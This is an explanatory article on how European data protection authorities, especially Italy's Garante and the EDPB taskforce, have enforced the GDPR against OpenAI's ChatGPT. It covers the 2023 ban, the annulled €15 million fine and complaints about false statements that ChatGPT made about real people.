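# Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna on European data protection enforcement against ChatGPT and generative AI

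## Who Zanfir-Fortuna is, and her argument that data protection authorities regulate generative AI

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna is a scholar of European data protection law who works at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation in Washington. In August 2023 she published a short article, "How Data Protection Authorities are De Facto Regulating Generative AI". She argued that the public bodies which enforce data protection law had in practice become the first regulators of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Most of her examples concern ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft when she wrote, and the authorities relied on older laws about personal data, which in Europe meant the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since May 2018.

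### Her career and her employer

Much of her work concerns the rights that the GDPR gives to "data subjects", the people the data is about. She completed a doctorate on those rights at the University of Craiova in Romania in 2013, according to a research group's profile, LSTS's *Gabriela Zanfir Fortuna*. Her thesis examined how civil courts adjudicate them, and she later published a book on them in Romanian, according to EDPS's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*.

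Zanfir-Fortuna worked at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, before she moved to the United States in 2016. She was on the team that advised the EU legislator while it drafted the GDPR, and on the litigation team that appeared before the EU's Court of Justice. According to the World Bank's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, she handled enforcement as well as policy, and took part in the Article 29 Working Party, the forum of national authorities that preceded today's European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

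She wrote the chapters on Articles 13, 14, 15, 21 and 82 in Oxford University Press's 2020 commentary on the GDPR. Those articles cover what organisations must tell people about the use of their data, the right to see the data, the right to object, and compensation. Article 14 probably matters most for chatbots, since it concerns data that an organisation did not get from the person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna* page now gives her title as Vice President for Global Policy; older biographies have Vice President for Global Privacy. She was evidently still making the argument in 2024, since the same page lists a keynote that year titled "Unregulated? Think Again", at a workshop of an AI research conference in Vancouver.

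Companies that handle personal data pay to belong to Zanfir-Fortuna's employer, the Future of Privacy Forum. The Forum describes itself on its *About* page as bringing together corporate leaders, academics, civil society, regulators and policymakers. It has more than 230 member companies. The fees on its price list run from $15,000, for start-ups and non-profits only, to $100,000 or more. At the top level, a company can consult staff on its internal programmes and product reviews, and gets strategic guidance on public policy. The Forum also receives grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, and support from the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative for work on young people's privacy in education, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). The report does not break income down by source, so the corporate share is unclear.

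The Forum has ties to both AI companies and regulators. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Advisory Board* includes senior privacy staff from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, alongside law professors and consumer advocates, all serving in a personal capacity. When the Forum set up a Center for AI in 2024, its founding council included both an OpenAI lawyer and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, which was then investigating OpenAI. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) maintained in a statement of its principles that it keeps complete control over its projects and publications and is not the policy voice of any group of companies. The 2023 article is mostly a list of official actions that anyone can check, so the Forum's independence matters less than it would for an article about what the law ought to be.

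### Why a chatbot falls under the GDPR

Suppose a local newspaper's website names a dentist in Bologna, Maria Rossi, in a story about a quarrel with a patient. A program copies the page along with billions of others, which is called scraping, and the text becomes part of a language model's training data. Years later, someone asks a chatbot about dentists in Bologna, and it produces a sentence about Rossi.

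Her name and the quarrel are personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. They are personal data even though the newspaper had already published them, and even if the chatbot gets the story wrong. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, separates three steps: collecting the text, training the model, and generating output. The GDPR applies to collection, even before any training begins, and to an answer that names a real person. Training is harder to classify because a finished model is a very large array of numbers, and it is debatable whether it still contains Rossi's data. For Ruschemeier, that depends on how likely it is that somebody could reconstruct the training data from the model. Popular models keep producing identifying information, so one cannot assume that training has made the data anonymous.

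The GDPR places responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. Ruschemeier considers it indisputable that developers such as OpenAI are controllers when they train their models. It is less clear who the controller is for a particular answer, because the user's question also helped produce it. The GDPR also applies to organisations outside the EU, such as California-based OpenAI, if they offer services to people inside it.

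The controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Rossi never consented and has no contract with the developer, and no developer could ask everyone who appears on the web for consent. That leaves legitimate interests, which allow personal data to be used without consent if the use is necessary for a lawful interest that the person's own interests do not override. Ruschemeier sees no other plausible basis for scraping and has serious doubts about this one.

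Rossi also has the right to ask what data the company holds about her, to have mistakes corrected, to have data erased in some circumstances, and to object to their use. She can only use these rights if she knows that the company has her data, so Article 14 requires the controller to inform her unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Ruschemeier doubts that a developer that scraped the whole web can rely on this exception if it knew before building the model that it would be unable to deal with individual requests.

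If the company ignores her, Rossi can complain to her national data protection authority, Italy's Garante. The authority can investigate, order changes, restrict or ban a use of personal data, and impose fines. The maximum fine for the most serious infringements is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a chatbot, a ban is arguably a greater threat than a fine, because a service that may not process the personal data of people in Italy can hardly operate there.

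### The article of August 2023

Zanfir-Fortuna explains that data protection authorities moved first because generative AI needs enormous amounts of data, both to train and to run, and some of those data are personal. The example of Rossi suggests that they also had no need to wait for new legislation. The law already gave them duties and powers, whereas the EU did not publish its AI Act until July 2024.

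She then lists the legal concerns that the authorities had raised. They had asked what legal basis covered the personal data in the training material, and they doubted that developers were open enough about those data or about how they handle what users type in. They were concerned that people had no good way to see their data, erase them or object to their use, and that correcting a false statement in a chatbot's output looked impossible. Her list also includes security, sensitive data such as health information, children's data, and the duty to build data protection into a product from the start.

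Her evidence is a survey of eight actions under way or complete by the beginning of August 2023, all of them about OpenAI.

| Body | Month in 2023 | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante | March | Emergency order, lifted about a month later | Legal basis, transparency, rights, children |
| Canada's federal privacy commissioner, joined in May by three provinces | April | Investigation after a complaint | Use of personal data without consent |
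| EDPB | April | Taskforce of national authorities | Coordination of European cases |
| Ibero-American Network of data protection authorities | May | Coordinated action | Risks to users' rights over their data |
| Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission | June | Regulatory notice | Sensitive data; information in Japanese |
| US Federal Trade Commission | July | Investigation | Unfair or deceptive practices, including harm to reputations |
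| Brazil's data protection authority | July | Investigation | Compliance with Brazil's data protection law |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission | July | Fine and list of shortcomings | Unreported data breach; consent, transparency, children |

The authorities' own account largely supports hers. In 2024 the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities, collected information from its members about what they had done. Zanfir-Fortuna sits on its Reference Panel, a group of outside experts, but the information came from the authorities. The Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024) confirms the Canadian, Japanese, Korean and Ibero-American actions. It differs from her account only in dating the start of the Ibero-American action to August 2023 rather than 8 May.

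The eight entries differ in kind, however. Two are networks in which authorities coordinate their work. The US Federal Trade Commission is a consumer protection agency, and the United States has no general federal data protection law for it to enforce. Japan did intervene, but mildly. In its notice, it asked OpenAI to take safeguards against mishandling sensitive information during training and to state in Japanese, as well as English, what it used personal information for.

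Zanfir-Fortuna acknowledges that enforcement was at an early stage. Only Italy and South Korea had taken enforcement measures, and she treats even those as preliminary. The Korean commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about €2,400, by the Global Privacy Assembly's conversion) for failing to report a data breach in its payment system, but that duty is not specific to generative AI. The commission addressed generative AI in an accompanying list of shortcomings, which included a lack of proper consent, too little transparency, and no parental consent for children under 14. The Italian order was the only measure in the survey that took ChatGPT offline anywhere.

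She concludes from the survey that although the authorities' statutes and legal traditions differed, they found similar duties in the law and had similar concerns, which gave them a good basis for acting together. Her main evidence is a statement on generative AI that the data protection authorities of the G7 countries adopted in Tokyo in June 2023. The G7 authorities raised the question of a legal basis separately for the data used to train and test a model, for what users type in, and for what the model produces. They also covered security, accuracy, transparency, people's rights and accountability, and told developers to build privacy into their products from the design stage. Most of this matches the concerns she had identified in the individual cases.

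The match between the cases and the statement is informative, but it isn't independent confirmation, because several of the same authorities were behind both. The statement was not binding. It shows what the authorities thought the law required of developers at a time when almost none of the authorities had decided a case.

### What the article establishes, and how scholars have used it

The survey supports at least part of the claim in the title, because it shows that existing law already applied to generative AI in 2023. Within about four months, authorities on several continents had opened cases against the maker of a new product without any new legislation, and their questions overlapped heavily.

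"Regulating" can mean more than that, however. An authority that opens an investigation has not yet changed anything, and an order has less effect if a court later strikes it down. The article does not examine whether the actions would survive in court or whether they changed the models themselves, as opposed to the privacy notices and settings around them, and in August 2023 it was probably too early to judge either.

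A year later, the Canadian investigation remained open. In March 2024, after inspecting six companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, South Korea's commission recommended that companies better protect identification numbers and credit card details in training data, and tell users when human reviewers read what they type. Unlike the 2023 fine, such recommendations affect how developers build models. However, some of the authorities that responded to the Global Privacy Assembly reported that most of their complaints about AI concerned facial recognition, not generative systems.

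Later scholarship has used the article more as a catalogue of investigations than as a theory, though both examples come from one scholar, Ruschemeier. In a footnote to *Generative AI and data protection*, Ruschemeier cites it as an overview of investigations outside the EU, and does the same in a Cambridge handbook chapter of the same title. Ruschemeier's view that data protection authorities "are already AI regulators" is close to Zanfir-Fortuna's, but Ruschemeier supports it with the European cases. Ruschemeier is also much more pessimistic about the result, and thinks that rights designed for individuals fit badly with systems that take in nearly everyone's data at once.

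In *AI at risk in the EU*, Arnal accepts the GDPR as written but criticises how authorities apply it, arguing that they interpret the same text in contradictory ways and that companies shelve projects as a result. The British authority quickly accepted that Meta could train a model on its users' public posts. In the EU, under broadly the same rules, the EDPB took months to issue an opinion that national authorities then still had to interpret. These differences cast some doubt on the common ground that Zanfir-Fortuna saw among authorities in 2023, but they don't refute her. She surveyed the authorities while they were still asking questions, and authorities that asked the same questions could still reach different answers.

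## Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the fine and the court ruling that annulled it

Of the eight actions in Zanfir-Fortuna's survey, Italy's went furthest, and it began with a software fault. For about nine hours on 20 March 2023, some people who opened ChatGPT saw the titles of other users' conversations instead of their own. The fault also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI fixed it the same day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the Italian investigation, the fault affected 1.2 per cent of the subscribers active in those hours and may have affected 440 people in Italy.

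The Garante learned of the leak from press reports and opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 30 March its president signed an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy. The order cited Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR, and the Garante's main concerns had little to do with the leak. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told users and non-users what it did with their data, and that it had no legal basis for training its models on those data. ChatGPT also produced false statements about people, which conflicts with the duty to keep personal data accurate. Nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

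OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate and said that practically all online services raise privacy issues. The Garante's own record partly supports this criticism. The Garante later rated the failure to report the leak as an infringement of low gravity, and it sent OpenAI its first list of questions on 4 April, five days after issuing the order. Still, the Garante could see from OpenAI's website, without asking the company, that the service did not check ages and that the privacy policy did not mention people who had never used it.

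### The April conditions and the return of ChatGPT

OpenAI opened talks with the Garante and sent it a letter of commitments. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month.

Several of these would have helped someone like Maria Rossi, the dentist in the earlier example, who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining that it collected personal data to train its models, and give both users and non-users a way to object. It had to correct false statements about people on request or, where that was technically impossible, erase their data. It could no longer rely on its contract with users to justify training on their conversations, and had to choose between consent and legitimate interests. The Garante also wanted an age question at first login, a proper age check by 30 September, and an information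 campaign in the Italian media, on terms agreed with the authority, by 15 May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The Garante was satisfied that OpenAI had begun to carry out the measures, according to Data Protection Report's *The EDPB opinion on training AI models using personal data* (2025). OpenAI had published a notice on training, moved the link to its privacy policy so people could read it before registering, and chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis. It had also added a form through which people in Europe could object or ask for erasure.

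OpenAI did not fully meet every condition. On correcting personal data, it replied that it was still researching the problem and that people could write in. The Garante had told it to exclude minors on the basis of their stated age, but OpenAI turned away only those under 13 and admitted teenagers who confirmed that a parent had consented. The Garante let the service resume anyway, so the outcome looks more like a negotiated settlement than strict compliance. OpenAI later hired an outside firm, Yoti, to check users' ages from a selfie, an identity document or a credit card, but only in Italy.

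The campaign went badly. On 15 May one Italian newspaper ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI placed a notice in that paper and one other. OpenAI had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected strongly three days later. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages. In June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended audience.

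### Why Italy could act alone

Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company established in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment, called the lead authority. The rule does not cover companies with no EU establishment, so every national authority can act against them on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, so the Garante could act without another authority's agreement.

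Sources differ on when OpenAI established its Irish company. It was formed on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order, according to the Court of Rome's later judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026). *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an analysis published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, a legal commentary group, gives the date as February 2024. The two dates mark different events. The company was registered in March 2023, but it took over as provider and controller for European users on 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority also confirmed its status. The Garante and the court both treated the February date as decisive. The EDPB had already said in a 2019 opinion that an establishment must be a real and lasting operation, so registering a company was not enough.

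The Garante had sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, 20 days before Ireland became the lead authority on 15 February. It kept the infringements it considered finished before that date and sent Ireland those it considered still under way. The second group included the two questions that matter most for generative AI, so Italy never ruled on whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breach the accuracy principle or whether legitimate interests can justify training on personal data.

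### The €15 million fine

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI, and it announced the decision on 20 December. This was the first GDPR fine for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

| What the Garante found | GDPR articles | Date it considered the infringement complete | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis for training before launch | 5(2), 6 | 30 November 2022 | €9 million, jointly with the next two |
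| Inadequate information for users and non-users | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | 30 November 2022 | Included above |
| No age check at registration | 24, 25(1) | 30 November 2022 | Included above |
| Leak not reported to the Garante | 33 | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Information campaign not carried out as ordered | 83(5)(e) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

More than a third of the fine was for the failed publicity campaign, which was not directly about how OpenAI handled data.

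The Garante held that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before ChatGPT went public on 30 November 2022. This finding is narrower than some summaries suggest, because the Garante did not hold that OpenAI lacked a valid legal basis. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, without expecting a mass audience, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the service and used it. Its lawyers started work on an assessment of legitimate interests on 11 January 2023 and finished a draft on 24 February. The Garante considered this too late, because whether a company offers a service to people in the EU depends on the company's intent, and OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world.

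The part of the decision on transparency seems hard to fault. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and notices it had published since 2016. The Garante answered that ordinary people had no reason to read them, especially people who did not use ChatGPT. The privacy policy existed only in English. It mentioned improving the company's services, but few readers would have understood from this that OpenAI trained models on their conversations.

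OpenAI also argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires an age verification system. The Garante relied on the company's own terms, which required a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17. Without any check, OpenAI could not show that its contracts with these users were valid, and it relied on those contracts as its legal basis for providing the service. The Garante dropped a related charge under Article 8, which covers children's consent, because OpenAI did not rely on consent. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) includes Article 8 and the accuracy principle in its opening list of infringements, but the Garante upheld neither charge.

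OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish authority within the 72-hour limit, one day before it formed its Irish company, and assumed that the authority would pass the report on. The Garante held that OpenAI should have notified every authority whose residents the leak affected.

The total came to about 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, well below the 4 per cent ceiling. The Garante considered OpenAI grossly negligent. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data could have included anyone in the country with information about them online. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI fined €15 million* (2024) reported that OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and put it at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue at the time. The GDPR, however, sets the ceiling by worldwide turnover, and most of the people whose data OpenAI had collected were not its customers.

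The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The campaign had to explain how ChatGPT works, what data OpenAI collects for training, and how people can object or have their data erased. Chiara notes that the Garante had never before used its power to order such a campaign.

### The annulment

OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days. It appealed to the Court of Rome instead, and the appeal automatically suspended the order to run the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026, in judgment 4153/2026, the court annulled the whole decision.

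OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court decided only the first, that the Garante had no power to issue the decision. The full reasoning became available on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The judge relied on the EDPB's 2019 opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its main establishment in the EU, unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The opinion is not binding, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance. The Garante took its decision in November 2024, nearly nine months after Ireland had become the lead authority.

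The Garante had argued that the opinion covered only infringements that were still continuing, citing its statement that the problem arises "mainly" with these. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also objected that, to find out which authority was competent, a court would first have to decide whether each infringement had ended, which is part of the substance of the case. A single investigation could then be divided between two authorities, as this one had been. Other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

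In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) criticise the judgment because the Irish authority's competence comes from OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, which did not exist until after the conduct at issue had ended. If Italy has lost the power to punish that conduct and Ireland never acquired it, nobody can punish it. They think the question should perhaps go to the EU's Court of Justice. They also say the court dropped the distinction between finished and continuing infringements without examining it, which is a little unfair because the judge gave several reasons for rejecting it. But the judge said little on their main point, holding that the case should have continued in Ireland without explaining, beyond citing the EDPB's opinion, how the Irish authority could punish conduct that had ended before it had any role.

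The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), describes the result as a procedural defeat for the Garante that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. That is true of the fine and the campaign, but less so of the findings, which the court neither confirmed nor rejected. Another authority could still reach the same conclusions about similar conduct. In March 2026 the Garante wanted to see the court's reasoning before deciding whether to appeal. There is no public report of an appeal.

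### What the ban achieved

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum analysis, written just after the annulment, there had been one final decision in Europe on the launch of ChatGPT, the Italian one that the court annulled. Several other authorities had opened investigations in 2023. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of one of them announced on a call that its decision was ready and would be published imminently, but it had not been published by March 2026.

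The count is correct for ChatGPT, but the analysis also calls the Italian decision the only final one on the period when generative AI reached the public. That leaves out the decision on Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. The Garante restricted Replika in February 2023, before it acted against ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for very similar failings: no identified legal basis, poor information for users and no age check.

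According to the same analysis, the 2023 order led to real changes to ChatGPT, including the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age checks, none of which would have happened voluntarily. The record supports only part of this claim. The best evidence for it is OpenAI's admission, at a hearing in April 2024, that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out of training until the Garante intervened. Users, however, had been able to opt out through customer support since the launch and through an online form since February 2023. The analysis also credits pressure from regulators with bringing OpenAI to Europe, but OpenAI had already formed its Irish company when the Garante issued its order. Other authorities' inquiries may still have hastened what followed.

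Most of the changes affected the notices, forms and login pages around the model. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw a model. The changes still mattered to someone like Rossi, who could now learn that OpenAI might have her data and could use a form to object.

Zanfir-Fortuna, who covered the emergency order in her 2023 article, does not appear to have commented publicly on the fine or the annulment. The annulment weakens her argument less than one might expect, because OpenAI challenged only the 2024 decision and the court did not rule on the 2023 order. The judge also accepted that the Garante had acted lawfully when it opened formal proceedings in January 2024. In spring 2023 the Garante got OpenAI to change how it ran ChatGPT without any AI legislation to apply, which is close to what she meant by regulating "de facto". The Italian case gives much weaker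 support to any claim that the authorities settled what the law requires, because the Garante passed the hardest questions to Ireland and the court did not reach the rest.

The order also worked because OpenAI wanted to return to Italy. On 30 January 2025 the Garante imposed a similar restriction on the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). Unlike OpenAI, the companies did not negotiate, and the restriction was still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek has no EU establishment, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately. Christakis and Monga point out that if it opened an office in one EU country and had it recognised a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, the Court of Rome's reasoning would defeat that fine and every other one still pending.

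## The European taskforce on ChatGPT, false statements about people and the right to correct them

Italy had acted alone, and each of the other European data protection authorities could do the same and reach a different conclusion about the same product. On 13 April 2023, two weeks after Italy's order, the EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. Spain's authority announced a preliminary investigation the same day, and Germany's data protection commissioner had already said that Germany might follow Italy, according to Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023).

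The authorities used the taskforce to exchange information and look for a common approach. It could not decide cases, and each authority remained free to fine OpenAI or drop its own investigation. They also drew up a joint list of questions, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. This coordination slightly weakens Zanfir-Fortuna's point about the authorities' similar concerns, because the European ones were sharing information from April 2023 onwards.

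On 23 May 2024 the taskforce published a report on its work up to February of that year. The taskforce offered "preliminary views", which it described as the common denominator of the authorities' readings of the GDPR. These views did not bind any authority, and the national investigations were still open. The stricter authorities may well have believed that the law required more than the taskforce could agree on.

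### What the authorities agreed

The taskforce left the legality of scraping largely to the national investigations but was more definite about how a company must treat people afterwards. On fairness, it held that a company may not shift the risks of its business onto the people whose data it uses. OpenAI could not avoid responsibility by saying in its terms that users are responsible for what they type. Anyone who offers a chatbot to the public must expect people to enter personal data, and remains responsible if the model later repeats that data to someone else. OpenAI had proposed measures to address this, but the taskforce had not yet examined them, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

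On transparency, the taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell users clearly that it might train models on their conversations. It was more lenient about people like Maria Rossi, the dentist in the earlier example, whose data was scraped from web pages. As the law firm William Fry explains in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the taskforce accepted that the exception in Article 14 might excuse a company from informing each of them, though Ruschemeier is sceptical about that exception.

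In its most important passage, on accuracy, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI used personal data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to provide correct facts. But it said users were likely to take the answers as fact, including answers about people, so OpenAI had to warn them that the text might be biased or made up. The taskforce considered such warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

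The taskforce did not say what would satisfy the duty that companies were not meeting. Its specific guidance was about warnings, which AI companies generally give already, as G'sell (2025) points out in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*.

The taskforce was also cautious about correction. It noted that OpenAI steered people who asked for a correction towards erasure when a correction was not technically feasible, and it told the company to keep improving its procedures. It did not say whether OpenAI could lawfully offer erasure instead of correction.

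Yet the taskforce also held that a company cannot justify breaking the GDPR by saying that compliance is technically impossible, because the law requires it to build data protection into a product from the design stage. Taken literally, this would make a chatbot unlawful if its maker cannot correct it, but no authority has ruled that. The Garante had told OpenAI in April 2023 to erase data where correction was technically impossible, so it evidently thought that impossibility could affect the choice of remedy. The two positions are compatible if impossibility can change which remedy a company must provide but cannot excuse it from providing one, though the taskforce did not say so.

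### Three people who complained

The first complaint described here predates the report. Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, had asked ChatGPT for his biography. It gave the wrong title and date for one of his articles and credited him with several he had not written. On 27 March 2023 he asked OpenAI to correct the biography and to send him all the information it had about him. His lawyer describes what followed in a later complaint, *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023).

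OpenAI first said it had dealt with the request by blocking ChatGPT from responding to questions that contained Olejnik's name. On 18 April it wrote that it could not change the statement but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name, and asked whether he wanted that. This offer was odd because OpenAI had supposedly done this already.

Olejnik's request for access went little better. OpenAI sent a document about its use of his data and later some general explanations of its sources and models. He had also asked OpenAI to explain the logic behind any automated processing. OpenAI replied that it did not have to, because the duty covers only automated decisions with serious effects on a person, and a human always writes the prompt. In the first version of this reply, OpenAI stated, apparently by mistake, that it did make such decisions.

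Olejnik complained to Poland's data protection authority on 29 August 2023. The authority confirmed the following month that it was investigating, as Silicon UK reported in *Poland Probes OpenAI Over Data Protection Worries*. In November his lawyer sent a supplement, *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint* (Gawronski, 2023), proposing that the authority ask whether OpenAI had ever studied ways to correct its output, such as filters or a separate correction module. This seems the right question, since OpenAI would have little basis for calling correction impossible if it had never looked for a way to do it.

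The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed the second complaint with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024. It acted on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had got wrong. Schrems confirmed that he was the complainant, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). OpenAI had told him it could not correct the date and had not disclosed where it came from.

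According to G'sell, OpenAI maintained that the only effective remedy was to block all personal data about Schrems. OpenAI considered this unjustified because he is a public figure and the block would restrict freedom of expression and access to information. The argument has some force, since people have good reasons to ask about Schrems. But the harm it describes comes from blocking all his data, so it does not justify leaving the wrong date in place.

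In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third. OpenAI has since updated the model and ChatGPT no longer makes the claim, but noyb argues that the false information may remain in the training data. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the claim and adjust the model, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. The harm is far greater than in the other two cases. The demand for deletion is harder to assess, because if the model invented the story, the training data may never have contained it.

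### What it would take to correct a birth date

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Maria Rossi, an established dentist, was born, and it answers 1968 instead of 1974. She asks the company to correct the error, which has at least two possible causes. A page in the training data may contain the wrong year, perhaps because it is about another Maria Rossi. Or no page gives her birth date, and the model produced a year plausible for an established dentist. Rossi cannot tell which happened, and the company may not know either.

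The company could take several steps, which serve different rights. No authority or court appears to have settled which is enough, so the table gives one reading of the GDPR.

| Measure | Effect on the wrong year | Correction (Article 16) | Erasure (Article 17) | Objection (Article 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block answers about Rossi or her age | It stops appearing, but the model is the same | No | Only if the answer is all that counts as her data | Yes, for answers |
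| Delete the source page from the training data | The existing model can still produce it | No | For the stored page, not for the model | For future training |
| Retrain the model without the page | It may disappear, but the new model could guess wrongly again | No | Yes, for that page | Yes, for training on that page |
| Give the chatbot the right year when it answers | The right year usually replaces it | Closest to it | No | No |

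Blocking a name is quick, and regulators have recommended something similar. Gawronski notes that in October 2023 the Global Privacy Assembly proposed filtering a generative system's inputs and outputs as one safeguard against false statements about people. But blocking a very common name, such as Maria Rossi in Italy, would also suppress true and useful answers about everyone else who has it.

Retraining comes closest to erasure but is the most expensive option, because the company would have to discard the model and train a new one on data without the page. Researchers are working on a cheaper alternative, machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from an existing model. G'sell observes that both methods require the company to find the relevant data first, which is very hard in a large dataset, and that it is uncertain whether either would satisfy the GDPR.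 Neither method would supply Rossi's correct birth year, 1974.

The last measure in the table has become more practical since the first complaints. Ruschemeier writes that a search engine company can correct or delete a reference, but nobody can correct a language model's wrong answer for the future, because the model computes a new text for every question. This is less true of a chatbot that searches the web before answering, because it can take the right year from a reliable page. The chatbot could still misread the page or answer without searching, and Rossi may not want her birth date online at all.

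The legal result depends on which rule Rossi invokes. The accuracy principle requires OpenAI to take every reasonable step to erase or correct wrong data, so an effective block on answers about her might be enough. Article 16 gives her a right to correction, which a block does not provide, so it matters that the taskforce did not decide whether OpenAI may offer erasure instead.

G'sell concludes that compliance with the accuracy principle appears unattainable, because nobody can prevent a generative model from making mistakes or systematically correct them afterwards. That seems too strong, since the principle requires only reasonable steps. Stopping one known falsehood about one person, as OpenAI did for Holmen, is a much smaller task than preventing all errors. The argument is more persuasive when applied to the right to correction, which isn't limited to reasonable steps.

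### Whether a text predictor can be inaccurate

A more basic defence is that these rules do not fit a chatbot. OpenAI told Olejnik that ChatGPT predicts the next most likely word, which is not always the most accurate one. Such a model has no file on Rossi with a field for her date of birth. On this view, its answer is a guess, and there is no record that could be accurate or inaccurate. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* says that noyb's complaint goes "a bit too far".

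Hamburg's data protection authority partly supported this view in July 2024, arguing that the numbers inside a trained model do not correspond to information about identifiable people. The EDPB later took a different position, that some models do contain personal data. But the complaints are about a chatbot's answers, which even the Hamburg authority accepted may contain personal data.

"Maria Rossi was born in 1968" is information about an identifiable person as soon as it appears on someone's screen, whether or not OpenAI stored it beforehand. Ruschemeier argues that this holds whether or not the information is correct. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models may learn from personal information to recognise public figures, and that this helps them give more accurate answers. That also makes it hard for the company to maintain that accuracy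 does not apply to the output.

The defence is stronger on purpose, because the GDPR judges accuracy in light of what the data are for. If a user asks for a short story about a dentist, an invented birth date may not be legally inaccurate. The taskforce's remark that OpenAI does not necessarily aim to provide correct facts gives the company some support. But a user who asks when a real person was born wants a fact, and the taskforce recognised that users would treat the answer as one.

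Zanfir-Fortuna does not appear to have publicly taken a side in this dispute. In her 2023 article, she presents the problem of correction as the authorities' concern and does not say whether it makes a chatbot unlawful. Her Oxford chapters on access and objection predate ChatGPT and do not cover correction or erasure. She does not seem to have commented later on the taskforce or on false output about people.

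### The move to Ireland and the wider taskforce

All three complainants have had to wait, partly because of the one-stop-shop rule, under which Ireland had been the lead authority for OpenAI since February 2024. In May 2024 the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement between Schrems and OpenAI, and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. Schrems's side asked the authority not to apply the one-stop-shop rule. OpenAI answered his access request in June, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the complaint reached the Irish authority's complaint-handling unit. It was still pending there in December 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

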